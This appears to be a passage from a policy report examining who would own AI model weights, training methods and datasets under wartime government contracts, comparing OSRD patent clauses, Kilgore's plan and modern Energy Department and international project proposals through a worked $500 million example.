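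The government has bought stakes in 40 companies in little more than a year, according to Klaassen (2026) in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*. In August 2025 it took 9.9 per cent of the chip maker Intel in an $8.9 billion deal, largely by converting grants it had promised but not yet paid.

Klaassen objects that these purchases, unlike past bailouts, are meant to gain control rather than rescue companies, and that there is no plan to sell the shares later. The government has a particular conflict of interest in AI because it buys models, regulates their developers and would profit as a shareholder if those developers charged everyone more. It might also favour its own company over a competitor with a better model. To tighten the rules for purchases already under way, a Senate defence panel proposed limits on the Pentagon's direct investments, an oversight board and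 regular briefings, according to Williams (2026), in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*.

Shares in a developer also wouldn't give the government the model's weights, which belong to the company. Shares usually carry votes, a portion of any dividends and the chance to sell at a profit, but no right to copy the company's files or use its products without paying. Even a holder of half the shares would normally have to act through the directors, who owe duties to the other shareholders too. In the Intel deal, the government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the existing directors on most matters.

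A copy of the weights would let the Defense Department run the model and perhaps retrain it, but would bring the Treasury no income. Shares in the developer could address Kilgore's complaint that the public pays for research while private companies keep the profit. They would not advance his other aim, letting smaller firms use the results, and might hinder it, since the government's shares would be worth more if the company kept its competitors out. If the government owned shares in a developer that withdrew its model from the Air Force, the Air Force would still have to negotiate for it, invoke the Defense Production Act or buy from another company.

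## What would each set of wartime terms mean for model weights, training methods and later sales?

A government can avoid much of this trouble by settling the terms before the work starts. The hypothetical case below applies OSRD's two clauses and Kilgore's plan to an AI developer, using round numbers.

### A $500 million war contract

A developer has spent $2 billion of its own money on a base model. When war comes, the government pays it $500 million for a year's work, which produces:

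- a military model, which the developer makes by fine-tuning the base model's weights directly
- a training method that cuts the cost of training a large model by 30 per cent
- a dataset of battlefield records that the developer's staff have cleaned and labelled.

After the war, the developer trains a new commercial model from scratch. This would have cost $5 billion with its old methods, but it costs $3.5 billion with the new method.

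The wartime clauses dealt with inventions, so read literally they would cover little of what an AI developer produces. Weights and datasets aren't inventions in any ordinary sense, but the training method could be one. In that case, the long form would let the government patent the method if the developer chose not to. A developer that wanted to keep the method secret would have to publish it in its own patent or risk the government publishing it in a patent that the government owned. OSRD's industrial contractors generally wanted patents, so the rule did them little harm.

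The table treats the weights, the method and the dataset as inventions made under the contract and applies the principle behind each set of terms to them. It assumes that the contracting officer takes title under the short form, and that Kilgore's terms let the President withhold results for national security, as the 1946 compromise bill did.

| Asset | Terms | Owner | Who may use it, and for what | Do rivals get access? | When the war ends |
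|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military model | Long form | Developer | Developer for anything, government for defence | Only for defence orders | Both keep their rights |
| Military model | Short form | Government | Government for anything, others by permission | If an official agrees | An official can keep it closed or license it |
| Military model | Kilgore | Government | Government, then any company | Not while it is secret | Opens to all once secrecy ends |
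| Training method | Long form | Developer | Developer for anything, government for defence | Only for defence orders | Developer can keep rivals out of commercial use |
| Training method | Short form | Government | Government for anything, others by permission | If an official agrees | Developer has no guaranteed right to use it |
| Training method | Kilgore | Government | Any company, for anything | Yes, unless it is secret | Free to all once secrecy ends |
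| Dataset | Long form | Developer | Developer for anything, government for defence | Only for defence orders | Developer can train commercial models on it |
| Dataset | Short form | Government | Government for anything, others by permission | If an official agrees | An official decides who else may train on it |
| Dataset | Kilgore | Government | Government, then any company | Not while it is secret | Opens to all once secrecy ends |

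The military model causes the most trouble because it contains the base model. Under the long form, the government would have an option to buy a defence licence to the base model at a reasonable royalty. Because the base model cost $2 billion, that royalty could easily exceed the price of the war work. The short form had no such option, so the government could own the military model without having the right to run it.

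Kilgore's 1945 bill would have let a contractor keep an invention in which it had already invested heavily, and this developer has invested four times as much as the government. The developer might therefore keep the military model even under Kilgore's terms, subject to a government licence, while the training method went to the public.

A drafter could close the gap with a term from the Department of Energy's *Class Deviation § 910.362 Intellectual Property* (2021). The department's awards normally do not affect background rights, but in special circumstances an award can let the department require the owner to license existing inventions, restricted data and restricted software to third parties. The department meant this to help bring products to market. Similar wording could let a second defence contractor use the base model.

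### Who gets the $1.5 billion?

The method saves the developer 30 per cent of $5 billion, or $1.5 billion, three times what the government paid for the year's work. Suppose two rivals each plan a commercial model of the same size, and the method works equally well for them. The next table shows who would gain before any change in customer prices, assuming a royalty of $600 million per company wherever the owner charges one.

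| Arrangement | Developer | Two rivals together | Government | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long form, developer keeps the method to itself | $1.5 billion | 0 | 0 | $1.5 billion |
| Long form, developer sells a licence to each rival | $2.7 billion | $1.8 billion | 0 | $4.5 billion |
| Short form, government charges all three companies | $0.9 billion | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion | $4.5 billion |
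| Kilgore's terms, free to all three companies | $1.5 billion | $3.0 billion | 0 | $4.5 billion |

Under Kilgore's terms, the developer still saves $1.5 billion on its own model but loses its lead, because each rival's costs fall by the same amount. Under the long form, the developer could earn $1.2 billion by licensing both rivals, but it would refuse if it expected to lose more profit than that to their cheaper models. The rivals would then miss a combined saving of $3 billion on a method the public had paid for, and the long form gave the government no power to require a commercial licence.

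The short form has the widest range of outcomes because an official decides who gets a license. The official could license only the developer, at no charge, which would leave the developer as well off as under the long form. The official could also refuse everyone, including the developer, as companies feared in 1940. The developer would then have to spend $5 billion on a model it knew how to train for $3.5 billion, and its engineers would have to avoid using a method they had learned.

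Customers might get some of the saving. Training is a one-off cost, so cheaper training doesn't make each answer cheaper to produce. A developer with sole use of the method would therefore have little reason to cut its prices. Three companies with the same method would be under more pressure to cut theirs. If they passed on half the saving, customers would gain $2.25 billion and each company would keep $750 million. The companies might instead spend the money on larger models, since $5 billion would buy training that used to cost about $7.1 billion.

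The terms would also affect the price of the war work. A developer that expected to lose all use of the method might ask for $2 billion for the year instead of $500 million, to make up for the saving it would lose. A guaranteed free licence would remove much of the reason for the higher price. The developer might also accept less if it expected a rival to discover the method independently within a year.

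### How to tell what the contract produced

All these sums assume the method came out of the war contract, and the developer has a strong financial reason to show it didn't. Inside Government Contracts' *DOE Announces a New Funding Opportunity Under the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes the usual modern test, which covers an invention "conceived or first actually reduced" to practice during work under the award.

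Suppose an engineer thinks of the method in February and tests it on a small model in March, at the company's expense. The contract starts in April, and the first full-scale trial follows in June with government money. If the March test showed that the method worked, the invention is private. If only the June trial showed it, the invention falls under the contract. A $2 million test could therefore determine who holds the rights to a $1.5 billion saving, and a developer that expected a war contract would have good reason to run such tests before it started.

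Weights are harder to trace than methods because a single training run can mix private and public money. In each step of training, the computer changes the weights according to a rule such as

w_new = w_old − η · g(w_old, b)

where b is a small batch of examples, g is the direction in which the model's errors on those examples rise fastest, and η sets the size of the step. A developer with complete records could add up the changes from every batch the government paid for. But each change depends on w_old, which reflects all the earlier batches, private ones included. The same government data would have produced different changes if it had come earlier or later in the run. The total therefore shows what happened while the government was paying, and it doesn't isolate what the government's money achieved.

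Other measures conflict. If the developer combines military and commercial data in a $400 million run and charges the government $100 million, the government has paid 25 per cent of the cost. The military examples might make up only 5 per cent of the data yet account for nearly all the improvement on military tests. The developer could measure their effect by repeating the run without them, but that might cost another $300 million. Tests on smaller models would be cheaper but less reliable.

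It's much easier to keep the work separate from the start. The developer can store a dated copy of the base model before the contract begins, do the government's training on a separate copy, and log the data and computing each side pays for. If the two sides have to share a training run, they can agree on their shares in advance. That split would be somewhat arbitrary, but probably no more so than one experts argued over after the war.

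Current research contracts already contain some useful definitions. The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), templates for the Genesis Mission, define an "AI Artifact" to include model weights that a project creates, uses or improves, and a "Project AI Artifact" as one developed through the funded work. In the invented case, the base model would be an AI Artifact and the military model would be both. These labels would help the two sides negotiate, but they don't show how to divide a file of weights that belongs in both categories.

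Under the same templates, the department withholds a milestone payment until the developer certifies its inventions, much as the Army withheld final payment until someone had examined the laboratory notebooks. When delivering a model, the developer must also certify that it has reviewed every dataset, software library and pre-trained model that went into the model, and that to its knowledge it has sufficient rights to them. This certification covers the developer's right to use these components but doesn't record who paid for them.

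Evans and Conroy note that contractors on later defence contracts must identify software components in which the government already has rights and avoid charging for those rights again. If the developer sold its new commercial model to the Defense Department, it would have to work out whether the price included code for a method the department had already paid for. A mistake could lead to accusations of a false claim.

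Ownership of general lessons is the hardest to assign. IPWatchdog asks when something an AI system learns about organising work at an agency is far enough removed from the agency's data for the contractor to own it. The same question applies to what the engineers learn. After a year of failed experiments paid for by the government, they will know which approaches to avoid, and no patent or file of weights records that knowledge.

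A mistake in tracing a method's origin does less harm under the long form than under the other terms. If an official wrongly attributes the method to private work, the government may have to pay for a defence licence it should have had free. Under the short form or Kilgore's terms, the same mistake determines who owns the method and whether rivals can use it commercially.

### Terms a drafter would have to add

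Patent clauses could be short because patent law already provided much of what the two sides needed, including publication and an expiry date. A contract for model weights has to spell these out.

**Delivery and custody.** Under the long form, the government could have a competitor make defence equipment, which for model weights means giving the competitor a copy. The contract should specify which files the developer delivers, whose computers hold them, which contractors may have copies, and who pays if a copy leaks. Liability for leaks matters a great deal because a leaked military model would also expose most of the value of the $2 billion base model. An outside custodian could hold the encrypted weights and release them only if the developer went bankrupt or stopped supporting the model.

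**The developer's restrictions on use.** *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that the dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department doesn't arise when the government controls the weights, but that control would only remove the developer's power to switch off the service. If the contract forbade certain uses, the government would still breach it by using the model in those ways on its own computers. It would also need the right to retrain a model that refused its requests.

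OSRD's licence covered every defence purpose. A drafter who wants the same result should specify that the developer's ordinary terms of service don't apply. If the developer insists on exceptions, the contract should list them and specify who decides whether a particular use falls under one. The two sides could also suspend some restrictions during the war, but the developer would want a date for restoring them.

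**Successor models.** The long form would give the government defence rights in the method but no rights in the weights of the developer's new commercial model. The Army could pay another contractor to train an equivalent model for $3.5 billion, but it couldn't demand a copy of the one that already existed. A contract could extend the government's rights to later models in several ways:

| Which later models the government may use | Does this include the new commercial model? | What the two sides would have to trace |
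|---|---|---|
| Those the developer makes from the military model's weights | No, because the developer trained it from scratch | The ancestry of the weights |
| Those the developer trains with the new method | Yes | The methods used in private training runs |
| Those the developer releases before a fixed date | Yes, if the date is late enough | Nothing |

A fixed end date is the simplest rule, and one of the largest private agreements in AI uses it. Under a 2025 agreement, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products run through 2032 (OpenAI, 2025). The rights cover models made after artificial general intelligence (AGI) is reached, which broadly means AI as capable as people across most kinds of work.

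Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods were to end sooner, in 2030 or when an expert panel confirmed AGI, whichever came first. The agreement also limited the computing power Microsoft could use to build AGI with OpenAI's technology before anyone had declared AGI. In April 2026 Microsoft announced that its licence to models and products had become non-exclusive but would still run through 2032.

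Microsoft owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI, so it could get terms that an ordinary customer couldn't. Even so, their agreement shows that a developer will grant rights in models it hasn't yet made, and that the parties can set different end dates for rights to weights and methods.

A government that got only the military model's weights would gradually fall behind. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) explains that the holder of a model's weights can keep using and training it, but may be unable to rebuild it with different data or a new design unless the original developer releases the training recipe. The model can then become a "dead end" when new versions stop coming. For a government that wants to stay independent of the developer, the training method and dataset may be worth more in the long run than the military model. GSA's March draft proposed a much weaker protection, which would have required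 a contractor to make reasonable efforts to give agencies at least 30 days to try a major new version before withdrawing the old one.

**Conditions on later sales.** The long form didn't restrict where a contractor could make its commercial products. According to Inside Government Contracts, companies that take Genesis Mission funding must make products that embody or use a funded invention substantially in the United States, unless they get a waiver. A commercial model is arguably a product made using a funded training method, so a developer under that rule could need a waiver to train its $3.5 billion model in a cheaper data centre in Norway.

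The contract could let the developer keep a method secret for three years after the war work ends, then require it to teach the method to any American company that asks, for a reasonable fee. This would give the developer a head start on its next model or two while still giving rivals access before the method was obsolete. The developer should have to provide enough documentation and engineers' time to make the method usable. The obligation should end if someone else publishes the method first.

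**Return or deletion.** GSA's March draft would have required contractors to delete custom models, including all copies, backups and "derivatives", and to certify the deletion in writing. If the developer used answers from the military model to help train its commercial model, the government might argue that the whole $3.5 billion model was a derivative and had to be deleted. A careful drafter would define the term by a test that both sides could apply, such as whether a model started from the military weights or was trained on the military model's answers. The developer can't delete training methods that its engineers remember, so the contract has to rely on licences and limits on disclosure for those.

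OSRD's defence licence was irrevocable, so the parties never had to decide when the war was over. A licence that lasts only "for the war" needs an exact end date. President Truman proclaimed the end of hostilities on 31 December 1946, but the peace treaty with Japan didn't take effect until April 1952. An AI developer could go through several generations of models in a gap that long. A contract could avoid this dispute by setting a calendar date and giving the government a limited right to extend it.

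### The companies' argument and Kilgore's

The companies' argument from 1940 is in some ways stronger for AI developers. The government wants the developer's best researchers for a year, and their commercial work in that time may be worth far more than the contract. The researchers' skill comes from years of experiments that the developer paid for, including many that failed. They might well have found the training method anyway in their regular work for the company. If the government gives the method to rivals that lent nobody to the war effort, those rivals benefit at the developer's expense.

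A wrong decision is much harder to reverse when the asset is a secret. If an official licensed a patent to the wrong company in 1943, the patent still existed, and the government could usually revoke the licence. An official who releases the base model's weights by mistake destroys a $2 billion secret, and the developer can at best recover money. Because the military model contains nearly all of the base model, even a narrow claim to the government's own part can put the developer's main asset at risk.

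The scale of private investment also favours the companies. *Soft Nationalization* puts private funding in the frontier AI industry at more than $1 trillion and argues that a new Manhattan Project is therefore an unrealistic model. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Belfield estimates that buying the leading companies at market value would cost trillions. Belfield concludes that a government should want willing partners, and that letting companies profit from frontier AI is the most likely way to get them.

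Kilgore could answer that the $2 billion justifies the developer's title to the base model but not to the method. The government paid for the whole year in which the method emerged, so the developer took little financial risk on it. Under free licensing, the developer would keep its base model and its own $1.5 billion saving. It would lose only the power to stop others, who also paid taxes toward the contract, from saving $3 billion more.

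His case against private control is stronger for secrets than it was for patents. Any engineer could read the patent on the summing amplifier, but the public may never learn the training method it paid for if the developer keeps that method secret. An exclusive 30 per cent cost advantage also matters more in an industry where few companies can afford to train a frontier model.

The government may also contribute things the developer can't buy. The White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025), which created the Genesis Mission, describes federal scientific datasets as the world's largest such collection. Battlefield records would be at least as hard to get elsewhere. A project that ran on government data and supercomputers would be more like MIT's Radiation Laboratory, which worked under the short form, than like Bell Labs.

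In the invented case, Kilgore's argument for government ownership of the training method is the better one if the developer first thought of the method and tested it on the government's budget. An earlier private test would weaken that argument considerably, as would good evidence that the developer was about to find the method anyway. The developer has the better claim to the weights, since most of their value existed before the war. The claim to the dataset depends mostly on whose records went into it. The government's claim is very strong if the developer only cleaned and labelled military files, and much weaker if the developer collected most of the material itself.

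The developer's bargaining power could matter more than any of these facts. If two other companies could do the work nearly as well, the government could insist that the developer share its method. If only the developer could do the work, and it was willing to refuse, the government would probably have to offer terms close to the long form.

### Who would own the weights in a joint project?

Few published proposals for a national or international AI project specify who would own the weights. The clearest is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Under its draft treaty, a group of mostly democratic countries would jointly fund AGI and hire one or more companies to build it. The project would own the models and all other intellectual property from its work. This is a title policy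 in which an international body, rather than the government, holds title.

The project would need two-thirds of the votes to pass its intellectual property to a private company and let the company sell the results, or to release a model's weights. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares, the other founding members 15 per cent together, and countries in good standing 10 per cent. The remaining 23 per cent would be for sale to later members, including companies, but companies would get no votes.

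This could weaken the safeguard against American control. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or just over two-thirds. The proposal's summary also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree to major decisions. That would solve the problem, but the draft treaty omits this condition.

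Custody would be separate from ownership. If the technology allowed it, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founding member a part, so that unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders. This would guard against one country seizing the model, a danger that no patent clause had to address.

The draft treaty has no term for what a contractor brings to the project. If the project hired the developer in the invented case, the project would own the new model and the method, but a model fine-tuned from the developer's base model would raise the same problem as the military model. The treaty would also restrict later sales more than any OSRD clause did, because companies in member countries would need the project's approval to train any model above a set amount of computing. That would probably include the developer's next commercial model. Forethought calls the proposal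 a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

The plan takes its name and much of its structure from Intelsat, the organisation the United States and its allies formed in 1964 to run a global satellite network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), members invested in the system and got free access to all its inventions, technical data and information, while outside companies did the development under competitive contracts. This was closer to Kilgore's plan than to the long form, although it opened the results to members rather than to everyone. The report leaves the details of an AI version, including how to share the benefits, for later work.

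Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading AI companies. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which countries that paid more got more technology and earlier access. The proposal focuses on cost, security and decision-making. The American government would make the main decisions and have the greatest access. Companies and investors would want clear terms on access and benefits before joining, and would presumably ask early on who would own the weights.

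The Genesis Mission is the closest thing to a working national project. By July 2026 the Energy Department had selected 278 projects for it. Each company had to negotiate an "other transaction" agreement, which lets the department claim significant rights in new intellectual property, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Department of Energy Selects 278 Genesis Mission Projects* (2026).

The Department of Energy's sample agreements leave most decisions about ownership to the participants. Within 30 days of the start of funding, the partners in each project must sign a separate agreement that allocates the rights in the models they make. The developer must deliver the model for other scientists to use on the American Science Cloud, the department's shared computing platform. The samples are for unclassified research, so they don't deal with the secrecy that a military model would need.

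Separately from the Genesis Mission, the department plans a consortium with private partners to build scientific models from its laboratories' data. The department has asked what intellectual property rights the government, the laboratories and the developers should have, according to STM's *DOE asks for input on AI model development*.

In August 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced a series of scientific models whose weights anyone will be able to use and adapt. It is developing the first, Genesis-Science-1, with the AI company Arcee. The department described the models as "a shared public asset", an aim similar to Kilgore's. But publishing the weights doesn't settle who owns them, and other companies would still need the training methods to build the next model themselves.
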